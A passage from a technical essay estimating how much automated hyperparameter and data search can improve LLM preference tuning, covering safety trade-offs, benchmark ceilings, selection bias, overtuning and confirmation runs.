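| PPO instead of DPO on UltraFeedback (Ivison and colleagues) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 29% |
| UltraMix instead of TuluDPO, Llama (Djuhera and colleagues) | 3.9 | 2.1 | 54% |
| UltraMix instead of TuluDPO, Qwen (Djuhera and colleagues) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 83% |

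The first row starts from a carefully tuned recipe and the last two don't, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, better data appears to help several times as much as further tuning of the numeric settings. The 6% to 18% is a reasonable ceiling for a search that must keep its given data and reward model. These studies provide no upper limit for a search that may select or write its own data, as some research agents now do, because the last two rows show only what one team has achieved.

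People built UltraMix, so it also raises the baseline for automated tuning. A team that adopts it has to measure further gains from 56.04 rather than 53.96. An automated search that rediscovered the same dataset would not improve that team's best score.

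## Measuring the effect on safety

Most of the gains so far are in helpfulness, or in averages that give safety little weight. In the six-category average that Ivison and colleagues used, a 6-point drop in safety would lower the overall score by 1 point. A search that ranked recipes by this average would rank a recipe with that drop higher if any other category rose by 7 points.

### Large losses and small gains

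The safety score in that 2024 study is the average of results on ToxiGen and XSTest. Llama 2 scored 32.7 before any fine-tuning, and the SFT model scored 91.8. The table shows what DPO on some of the fourteen datasets did to instruction following and safety:

| Dataset | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | 44.2 | 91.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 50.7 | 58.1 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.8 | 67.3 |
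| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 46.3 | 89.5 |
| UltraFeedback, scores by aspect | 52.8 | 91.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 45.4 | 93.1 |
| Nectar | 47.8 | 93.1 |

Preference training raised the safety score by at most 1.3 points. With the worst dataset, which came from Chatbot Arena, the score fell by 33.7 points, more than half of what SFT had added to the base model. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers who vote on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer more toxic answers. With the other twelve datasets, safety stayed between 89.5 and 93.1.

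Some asymmetry is inevitable, because a score of 91.8 can't rise by more than 8.2 points. To allow for this, we can convert each score $s$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{100-s}$, which stretches out differences near the maximum. The gain is then 0.19 and the loss 2.09, so the loss is 11 times the gain, compared with 26 times in points. The score isn't a simple proportion, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the maximum score explains only part of the asymmetry.

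The choice of method can limit the damage from bad data. On the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, the PPO policy scored 79.4 for safety and the DPO policy 67.3, while PPO scored only 1.1 points lower on instruction following. One possible reason is that an SFT model seldom writes toxic answers for PPO to reinforce, whereas DPO trains directly on whatever answers the voters preferred. PPO was 2.3 points safer on average across five datasets, but 0.2 points less safe on the four with ordinary data, which exclude Chatbot Arena.

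A team with an ordinary dataset could therefore gain perhaps 1 or 2 points of safety on these tests, but it could lose a great deal by switching to the wrong data.

### Whether safety moves with helpfulness

Across the fourteen datasets, the correlation between instruction following and safety is −0.49, but this apparent trade-off depends on the two Chatbot Arena datasets. Without them, the correlation is 0.12. UltraFeedback raised instruction following by 8.6 points without changing safety, so a large gain in instruction following doesn't have to make a model less safe.

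Within UltraFeedback, though, there may be a trade-off between instruction following and safety. Of the subsets that Ivison and colleagues tested, the one with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, gave the best instruction following (50.3) and the worst safety (87.5). Chatbot Arena prompts also come from the public, so they may be part of the safety problem there too.

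Safety can also stay high while other skills get much worse. In the Llama 3 run with mixed prompts, reasoning fell by 20 points but safety was only 0.8 points lower than with the usual prompts, so neither score is a good substitute for the other.

### Learning rate, batch size and β

Few sweeps of preference tuning report safety separately, and Ivison and colleagues' sweep over $\beta$ doesn't. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tried five learning rates for DPO and scored both safety and general usefulness. They describe DPO as highly sensitive to the learning rate and 1 × 10⁻⁶ as the best rate overall. Gorbatovski and colleagues arrived at the same rate for DPO on the larger Llama, where they measured only helpfulness.

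*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) has a small sweep over $\beta$. It uses DPO to train a lightweight add-on, or patch, that makes an existing model safer. The sweep tracks toxicity along with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model (lower means more fluent):

| β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 |
| 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 |
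| 0.7 | slightly lower | above 14 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 halved toxicity. Raising it further reduced toxicity only slightly more and lowered fluency further. Under the usual reading of $\beta$, a higher value should have changed both measures less. Here it changed both more, which fits the opposite account in *SP^2DPO* and means that lowering $\beta$ to improve safety with this method would have made the model less safe.

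The rest of the evidence on numeric settings comes from fine-tuning, not preference tuning. These studies take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further on example answers, usually harmless ones, with no preference pairs. The model tends to become less safe as it moves away from its starting point, so the safest recipe is often not to train at all. In preference tuning on safety data, a higher learning rate could instead make the model safer. The fine-tuning studies are good evidence of how easily training damages safety, but they don't measure how much preference tuning could improve it.

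The clearest grid is an old one, from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). It covers Llama 2 7B Chat after one epoch on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Before training, GPT-4 judged 0.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests to be highly harmful. These are the percentages afterwards:

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
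| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Larger batches reduced harm up to a batch size of 64. Within the grid, tuning could reduce harm by at most 30.6 percentage points, the difference between the worst and best settings. But the best setting used the lowest learning rate tried, so an even lower rate might have done better.

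Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor optimization choices cause much of the safety damage blamed on fine-tuning itself. With a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. They identified unsafe answers by keyword matching, which is cruder than using a judge model. The drop of roughly 11 points is the gap between default and tuned settings, so a team that had already chosen these settings with safety in mind would have less to gain, at most the remaining 5 points on that test.

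Teams often don't choose hyperparameters by task performance alone, because the settings that are best for the task can be bad for safety. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, such as math and translation, at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. On most tasks, the higher rate improved accuracy but made harmful requests succeed more often. An automated search that maximized accuracy would have picked the higher rate on those tasks.

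Numeric settings also interact with data. *AsFT* (2025) tested two defenses that mix safety examples into the training data. Both worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose rapidly outside that range. A team that chose its safety data at one learning rate and then raised the rate could lose most of the protection.

### Choosing which examples to train on

How much harm a model learns from harmless data depends heavily on which examples it sees, and also on learning rate and batch size, as Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter!* Data labeled as safety data can do harm too. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples. They drew these from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows how often harmful requests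 succeeded, in percent, averaged over three benchmarks and seven tasks:

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.70 | 12.29 | 62.43 |
| Aegis, random | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.31 | 4.64 | 29.96 |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the success rate on Llama, while random examples from Aegis cut it by almost two thirds. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed either effect.

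For each harmful prompt, the selection method compares the model's own answer with the safe one in the dataset. It measures how strongly the model's internal activations for each answer resemble those for a refusal, and keeps the examples with the largest gap so that training targets what the model still gets wrong.

On BeaverTails with Llama, the method gained 45.5 points over random choice, but random choice is a weak baseline. The method considers only harmful prompts paired with refusals, and that filter probably accounts for much of the gain. A simpler method that also keeps only refusals, then samples evenly across types of harm, reached 27.89%. People who looked through the data would likely have applied such a filter, so the remaining 14.2 points are a better measure of what the more complex selection added. On Aegis, the same comparison shows a gain of only 1.7 points.

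A cleaner test of headroom starts from data that experts have already curated. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used the supervised fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, which contains 939,343 examples. For each example they estimated the direction in which it would push a model's weights, compared that with the direction for a set of unsafe answers, and removed the 20% that matched best. They call the result SafeTulu. They then trained three small models on it and attacked them with GCG, which appends an automatically optimized string to a harmful request:

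| Model | Full Tülu 3 data | Filtered by a judge model | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Reddy and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 22%" relative to the original rate. In percentage points, the improvement is 7 to 11, averaged over three training runs. Scores for capability and over-refusal mostly stayed close to those of the full dataset. Using the judge model to check each example for unsafe content and remove the same amount of data had almost no benefit. Much of what SafeTulu leaves out looks harmless, including simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems, so human reviewers would probably have kept it.

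This is fairly strong evidence that skilled curation can leave room to improve safety, at least against an attack the curators may not have had in mind. But the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and it's unclear how much of the gain would remain after a later round of preference tuning.

### Headroom with a minimum safety score

A team that cares about both helpfulness and safety can set a minimum safety score and look for the most helpful recipe that meets it. Let $H(\lambda)$ be the helpfulness of a recipe, $S(\lambda)$ its safety and $m$ the minimum. The headroom in helpfulness is then

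$$\text{headroom}(m) = \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda:\;S(\lambda)\ge m} H(\lambda) \;-\; H(\lambda_{\text{expert}}).$$

Raising $m$ removes recipes from consideration and never adds any, so it can only shrink this headroom or leave it unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recipe space contains five recipes:

| Recipe | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 50 | 92 |
| A | 51 | 93 |
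| B | 53 | 90 |
| C | 56 | 81 |
| D | 48 | 95 |

Without a constraint, recipe C is the best and the headroom is 6 points. With a minimum of 91, both B and C fail, so A is the best and the headroom is 1 point. Lowering the minimum to 90 allows B to pass and raises the headroom to 3 points. With a minimum of 94, only D passes. The experts' own recipe fails, so the headroom is −2 points, meaning the stricter standard reduces helpfulness by 2 points.

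Whether a safety constraint reduces headroom depends on which recipes people have already found. Without UltraFeedback, the 2023 Chatbot Arena dataset would give the best instruction following in the Ivison data, 6.6 points above the SFT model. Requiring a safety score of at least 90 would rule it out, and the best remaining dataset, Nectar, gains only 3.6 points. With UltraFeedback available, the same requirement doesn't reduce the gain, because the most helpful recipe also meets it.

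A sweep that reports only helpfulness can't be used to calculate constrained headroom. If its best recipe is unsafe, the published gain is too large and can't be corrected without safety scores for the runners-up. The 1 to 3 points estimated for numeric settings come from AlpacaEval 2, which doesn't test safety, so they are probably a little high for a team with a strict safety minimum. Recipes that only just pass also need retesting, since some will have passed by chance.

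If nobody can set the minimum in advance, a search can map the *frontier*, the set of recipes that no other recipe beats on both measures. In the example, the frontier is A, B, C and D. The experts' recipe isn't on it because A scores one point higher on both helpfulness and safety, so switching to A would be an improvement under any minimum that A meets.

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, ran this kind of two-objective search on Qwen3.5 0.8B. They varied settings and the system prompt to make responses less harmful and more relevant to the request, and report large improvements in both. Of the parameters they explored, encouraging more repetition in the responses had the most effect. That is an odd way to make a model safer, and part of the improvement may come from how the scores work.

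A better training method can also move the frontier itself. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tune with a loss that combines learning the task with a KL penalty for leaving the original model. Instead of fixing the weight of the penalty, they set it at each step to

$$\beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is a prediction, between 0 and 1, of how risky the current examples are. The task gets the remaining weight, $1-\beta_t$. Risky examples can therefore change the model only slightly, while harmless ones can change it a lot. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmful examples and scored the answers on five benchmarks, where 0 is harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.629, an existing constrained method 0.089 and theirs 0.065.

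The paper concludes that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training objectives that can't adapt, and isn't fundamental. The measured results are more modest than this conclusion suggests, since the older constrained method already achieved 96% of the improvement.

### What a near-maximum score can hide

On a test with a maximum of 100, measured headroom can't exceed 100 minus the experts' score. So a test that almost every model passes will show little headroom, even if the models are unsafe in ways it doesn't measure.

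The SFT version of Tülu 2 has a safety score of 91.8 and an XSTest score of 85.3. If the safety score is a plain average of XSTest and ToxiGen, the model scored about 98.3 on ToxiGen, so under 2% of its answers there were toxic. Eliminating toxic answers would raise the average by less than a point. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement is on XSTest, where the score is hard to interpret.

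Ivison and colleagues gave each policy 200 unsafe prompts, which it should refuse, and 250 safe ones, which it should answer. They combined the results into an F1 score, a standard way to balance two kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{a + b + 200},$$

where $a$ is the number of unsafe prompts refused and $b$ the number of safe prompts refused. A model that refused all the unsafe prompts and 69 of the safe ones would score 85.3%. So, nearly enough (85.4%), would a model that answered every safe prompt and complied with 51 of the unsafe ones. One of these models is irritating and the other is dangerous, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

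A model that refused everything would score 61.5% on XSTest and presumably 100% on ToxiGen. Its average of about 81 would be higher than that of any policy trained on Chatbot Arena data. A search that required an average of at least 80 would accept this model, while a search with separate limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal would reject it. Zhang and colleagues found that adding safety data that reduced harmful answers generally also increased refusals of harmless requests, and separate limits would help with this trade-off too.

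Low harm scores can also come from a lack of ability. Hu and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 2 7B on harmful requests in several forms. It gave harmful answers to 78.18% of plain requests but only 0.68% of encoded or encrypted ones, probably because it couldn't decode them. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the rate on encoded requests rose to 2.50%. On those requests alone, the base model would look safe and nearly impossible to improve. Plain requests left much more room for improvement. With the best supervised recipe, 14.09% of them still got harmful answers, and DPO reduced that to 6.59%, a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for the best datasets in the 2024 comparison.

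Safety results depend on the benchmark, even among benchmarks that all measure harmful answers. Goel and colleagues scored their ordinarily fine-tuned models on five of them, and the average harm score was 0.853 on HarmBench, 0.826 on HEx-PHI, 0.745 on SORRY-Bench, 0.409 on BeaverTails and 0.314 on PROBE-Bench. Moving from the older constrained method to theirs improved the score by 0.038 on SORRY-Bench but by only 0.012 on PROBE-Bench, so the choice of benchmark alone changes the apparent headroom by a factor of about three.

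The ceiling of 1 or 2 points therefore applies to toxicity and the kind of refusals XSTest covers. For resistance to attacks, the SafeTulu results suggest that small models trained on well-curated data could have gained at least 7 to 11 points. Neither figure applies to deception or sycophancy, which Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked on. A recipe could do well on every test in this section and still make a model more deceptive and more sycophantic.

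## Separating real differences from chance

Every gap so far is a difference between measured scores, which depend partly on chance. Two of Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs with the same setup finished half a point apart. Noise of that size hardly matters when recipes differ by 20 points, but it does matter for numeric settings, where the estimated headroom is only 1 to 3 points.

### Where the noise comes from

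The training seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on safety. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 150 models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The order of the examples accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse (95% interval 11% to 37%), compared with 49% for the pretraining data. In standard deviations, the effect of example order was about 60% as large as that of the pretraining data.

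Sampling adds noise because a policy can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. If a model refuses each prompt half the time, the refusal rate estimated from 20 answers to one prompt has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The standard error of the average over all the prompts is only about 0.2 points.

The test set is a sample of the prompts that someone could have asked. For a yes-or-no score with success rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a 50% success rate, that is 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 1.4 on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of grade-school math.

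A judge's random errors average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not. Chang and colleagues checked their judge model against human labels on 1,200 answers in a study of how much more alike two models' weaknesses are when the models share a pretraining run. The difference in correlation was 0.203 using the judge and 0.156 using the human labels. The human estimate has a wide interval (0.036 to 0.294), so the gap doesn't prove bias, but a judge that repeats its mistakes on similar answers would produce one like it.

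Suppose we train a recipe $r$ times and score each policy on the same $n$ prompts, with $m$ answers per prompt. If the sources are independent, the standard error of the average score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{r\,n\,m}},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between training runs, $\sigma_p$ the variation between prompts, and $\sigma_a$ the variation between answers to one prompt, including the judge's random errors. Judge bias isn't in the formula because more data can't reduce it.

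In an invented but plausible example, $\sigma_s$ is 1 point, $\sigma_p$ is 32 and $\sigma_a$ is 39. With one run and one answer to each of 805 prompts, the standard error is 2.0 points. Averaging four runs reduces it to 1.4. More runs can't bring it below 1.1, because they all use the same prompts.

Comparing two recipes on the same prompts makes the difference between their scores less noisy, since a hard prompt lowers both. If the prompt effects cancel completely, the difference between two recipes with four runs each has a standard error of 1.2 points. With separate sets of prompts, the standard error would be 2.0 points.

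Researchers can pair seeds in the same way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on training models to describe their internal activations in words, compares DPO with its SFT starting point for each of five seeds. The average gain on one measure was 0.089, and the standard deviation of the five differences was only 0.010. Pairing helps more when the seed strongly affects both recipes in the same direction.

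With few runs, the noise estimate is unreliable too. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five runs.

### How much the best score overstates

Suppose a search tries $k$ recipes that are all equally good, with true score $\mu$ and independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score is

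$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + \sigma\, m_k, \qquad m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The factor $k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the density for one of the $k$ scores being at $x$ and all the others below it.

| Recipes tried | Expected excess of the best score, in units of σ |
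|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 24 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

With a noise of 1 point, the best of 24 identical recipes will look almost 2 points better than average. This selection bias is as large as the headroom the sweep is meant to measure. But the bias grows slowly with the number of recipes, so a search of 1,000 has less than twice the bias of a search of 24.

The bias is smaller when the noise is correlated. Recipes in one sweep usually share test prompts and an SFT model, and neighboring points on a grid produce similar policies. If every pair of scores has a noise correlation of $\rho$, the shared part of the noise shifts all the scores equally and can't affect which one is highest. The excess is then $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_k$, which is 1.4 points instead of 1.95 when $\rho=0.5$.

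Chance also creates a gap between the best score and the runners-up. If 24 recipes were equally good and their scores had independent noise of 1 point, the best score would on average be about 0.6 points above the mean of the next two. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweep on the larger Llama, that gap was 1.0 points for DPO, so around half of it could be luck.

Real recipes do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true scores, also normally distributed. The best estimate of a recipe's true lead over the average is its observed lead multiplied by

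$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 point, the top-scoring of 24 recipes will on average appear 2.8 points better than the mean but really be 1.4 points better. Repeated runs are needed to estimate $\sigma$, and subtracting $\sigma^2$ from the variance of the observed scores then estimates $\tau^2$.

Even when the differences are large, the best option can change from one run to the next. Chang and colleagues identified the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates for each model. Among pairs of models that differed only in the post-training seed, 67% had the same top template.

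### Twenty variants of DPO

The best-known attempt to handle these problems in preference tuning is Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which bears on the ceiling for gains from changing the loss function. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. All 100 runs used preference pairs made from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and Li scored the trained models on the GSM8K test.

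These are some of the results, where the $p$-value is the probability of a difference from DPO at least this large if the two were equally good:

| Variant | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
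| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 independent comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be 62%. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. By that standard, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that loss functions are worth about 1 point and that "the upside is noise".

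The correction is a sensible guard against announcing a false winner. But a ceiling is a claim that no large gain exists, and for that we need to know how large a gain the test would have caught. If both methods have DPO's deviation of 2.27, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is

$$2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} = 1.44 \text{ points}.$$

With so few runs, a $p$-value of 0.0026 requires a difference of about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points. A variant would have to be truly better by about 7.7 points to have an 80% chance of passing the test. ORPO's deviation is smaller, but it would still have needed a lead of about 6 points.

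Li states that the design has 80% power to detect differences of 1 point or more, which the paper equates with 0.8 standard deviations. But 0.8 of DPO's standard deviation is 1.8 points, and the design has about a 2% chance of detecting a difference that size at the corrected threshold. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take roughly 150 runs of each method.

A finding of "no significant winner" does not rule out a gain of several points. The 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, without correcting for ORPO having been picked as the best of 19.

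The variants also differ more than chance would predict. I excluded the two worst, AlphaPO and SimPO, because they would exaggerate the differences. The other 18 averages have a standard deviation of 2.42 points, whereas run-to-run noise alone would produce about 1.07 if those variants were all equally good. Subtracting the noise as described above leaves about 80% of the variance as real differences, and reduces ORPO's estimated lead over DPO from 4.1 points to 3.3.

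### Problems with the runs themselves

That calculation relies on the reported deviations, which there is reason to doubt. Li discovered after the experiments that the training code never passed the seed to the component that orders the data, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order. The bug affected the 20-variant study, where, according to the appendix, 12 variants ended with byte-identical losses on all five seeds.

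Li used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so identical training should give identical scores. It did in another part of the study, where DPO scored exactly 51.18% on each of three seeds. But every variant in the 20-variant table has a deviation of at least 0.60. The source of that variation is unclear, so the $p$-values and the detection limit computed from it are uncertain.

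After fixing the bug, Li retrained four of the 20 methods with three working seeds each. IPO averaged 52.24% and DPO 49.08%, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. In the original comparison, IPO's lead was slightly smaller, and IPO was one of the variants that did not beat DPO significantly.

These are still gaps between untuned recipes. Li used fixed settings for every method, including $\beta=0.1$ for both IPO and DPO, although $\beta$ means something different in each loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a 1.4-point range among tuned pairwise losses, so some of IPO's advantage might disappear if both methods were tuned.

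SimPO shows the danger most clearly. Li's settings table gives it $\beta=0.1$ and a target margin $\gamma=0.5$, whereas researchers who tune SimPO commonly search from $\beta=2$ upward. Let $\delta$ be the winner's average log-probability per token minus the loser's. SimPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\delta - \gamma),$$

and reaching the target margin requires $\delta=\gamma/\beta$. At $\beta=2$ this is 0.25, so the winner's tokens have to be about 1.3 times as probable as the loser's on average. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 5, a factor of 148, which is practically out of reach.

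Apart from the constant factor $\beta$, training pushes on a pair with strength $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\delta)$. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, this strength falls from 0.62 to 0.18 at $\beta=2$ but only to 0.60 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, training therefore keeps pushing almost as hard on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. Without a run at a normal $\beta$, we can't say how much of the 11.5-point deficit this explains, but a good part is probably due to tuning. If so, the study's one significant result is evidence that settings matter a great deal.

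### A ranking that depends on model size and scoring

Li also compared five methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the ranking reversed. "Strict" scoring requires the answer in the expected format, while "flexible" scoring is more lenient about format:

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
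| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict scoring, SimPO ranked last on the small model and first at 7B, with the same listed settings. Its lead over DPO at 7B is only 2 points, and the repeated runs there gave identical scores, so they don't measure training noise. With flexible scoring, SimPO drops to fourth, so most of the reversal between it and the other preference methods seems to concern formatting, as Li also argues. Whatever the cause, a team that chose its loss function on the small model would have rejected SimPO, which had the best strict score at 7B.

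Li tested only math, and didn't train on helpfulness preferences or use a judge. The differences didn't hold even on a harder math benchmark, where five methods finished within 0.54 points of one another and the standard error of a single score is about 0.6. The study is evidence that a new loss function at default settings rarely brings a very large improvement, but it doesn't support a ceiling of 1 point.

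### When more tuning picks a worse recipe

Selection bias makes the winner's score too high even when the search has picked the best recipe. A search can also abandon a good recipe for a worse one that scored higher by chance on the validation set, the data used to choose between recipes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this *overtuning*. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the recipe with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current incumbent's error on fresh data minus the lowest fresh-data error of any incumbent up to that point.

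To compare searches, relative overtuning is used. It is the gap in true error between the final recipe and the best incumbent, divided by the largest improvement that any incumbent achieved over the starting recipe. Suppose the starting recipe has a true error of 20%, the best incumbent 15% and the final recipe 16%. The search has lost 1 of the 5 points it had gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the final recipe is worse than the starting recipe.

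Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning runs, mostly for standard machine-learning methods. They set aside the 38.5% of searches in which tuning brought almost no improvement on test data. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain, but in about 10% the final recipe was worse than the starting one. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had severe cases in more than 15% of searches.

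In a model fitted to one collection, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect leveled off, and the fitted odds peaked around three quarters of the way through a search of 500 recipes. Bayesian optimization overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts, perhaps because its surrogate smooths out some of the noise.

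None of these searches involved preference tuning, so the percentages may not carry over. But preference tuning has the conditions for overtuning. Teams often choose recipes based on several hundred judged prompts, close to the size of the smallest datasets in that analysis, and the top recipes often differ by less than the noise.

### Confirming a gain

A second round of measurement removes most of the bias:

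1. Before the search, set aside test prompts that nobody will use for choosing recipes, preferably with a different judge as well.
2. When the search ends, pick a few finalists and include the experts' recipe among them.
3. Retrain every finalist on several new seeds, using the same seeds for each recipe, and check that changing the seed really changes the run.
4. Score all the policies on the reserved prompts and compare them prompt by prompt.
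5. Report the gain from these new scores only, with its standard error, next to the larger gain seen in the search.

The experts' recipe needs new runs too, because its old score may have been high or low by chance. Choosing the best finalist by its new scores also reintroduces a little selection bias. With four equally good finalists, the winner will look about one standard error better than it is. A team can avoid this by naming its candidate before the confirmation runs, or by using half of the new scores to choose and reporting the other half. For example, Chang and colleagues used half of the answers to pick the tenth of jailbreak prompts that worked best on each model, then measured those prompts' success rate on the other half.

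Suppose the best recipe in a search scores 53 points and the experts' recipe scores 50. Four new runs of each average 51.6 and 50.2, so the gain to report is 1.4 points, less than half the original 3. With the standard error of 1.2 from the earlier example, the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 3.8, so the team still can't say whether the search found a better recipe than the experts'.

Khorasani and colleagues selected their version of DPO, which learns a scale for each prompt, on one set of prompts and tested it on another. Its win rate against DPO was 68.0% on the 400 prompts used for selection and 65.3% on 800 new ones. Most of this 2.7-point drop probably came from DPO doing better on the new prompts rather than from selection bias, because the ten other methods in the comparison also fell, by 2.3 points on average, against the same DPO answers.

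That check accounts for chance variation in the prompts but not in training, because every policy was trained with a single seed. Khorasani and colleagues note that their confidence intervals treat the trained policies as fixed and are not adjusted for selection.

Confirming a small gain can take more runs than finding it. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gain at the 0.05 significance level requires 17 unpaired runs of each recipe. Those 34 runs are ten more than it takes to run a full grid of 24 recipes like those in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweep once. Pairing runs by seed could reduce the number to six or seven per recipe if the two recipes' scores had a correlation of 0.75 across seeds.

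## Turning score differences into a ceiling on speedup

Automated tuning can help a team finish with a better model or finish an equally good one sooner. A confirmed gain in points measures only the first benefit, and remaining headroom limits only that one. For quality up to the level the experts reached, we can calculate the speedup by counting runs and hours. The experts stopped there, so for higher quality we have to guess how long people would have taken, which requires a rate for converting points into time.

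Two tasks with the same headroom can need very different amounts of tuning, because good recipes are rarer when more settings matter near the optimum, as *Small-Scale Experiments* also notes.

### Counting runs

A grid of six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, like the ones Gorbatovski and colleagues used, takes 24 runs. Ivison and colleagues needed 9 hours for one DPO run on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that pace, the grid takes nine days if the runs are done one after another. A search that finds an equally good recipe in 8 runs takes three days, which makes this stage three times as fast. One PPO run took Ivison and colleagues about 60 hours, so with PPO the grid would take 60 days and the search 20. The speedup is the same, but the search saves 40 days instead of 6.

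This factor of three depends on the baseline, just as headroom does. Ivison and colleagues searched at most nine combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for DPO and ended at settings that other developers had already published. An 8-run search would have saved them at most one run. They could have skipped the search by keeping the published settings, although they couldn't have known in advance that it would end there.

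Confirmation runs also reduce the speedup. If the grid and the search both end with 8 extra runs to check the winner on new seeds, the totals are 32 and 16 runs, and the search is only twice as fast.

Some of the time that automation saves comes from running jobs back to back, not from choosing better recipes. Someone who starts one 9-hour run each working day takes nearly five weeks to finish the grid. A script that starts each run as soon as the last one ends finishes the same grid in nine days, which is about 3.5 times as fast.

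### Random trials and parallel runs

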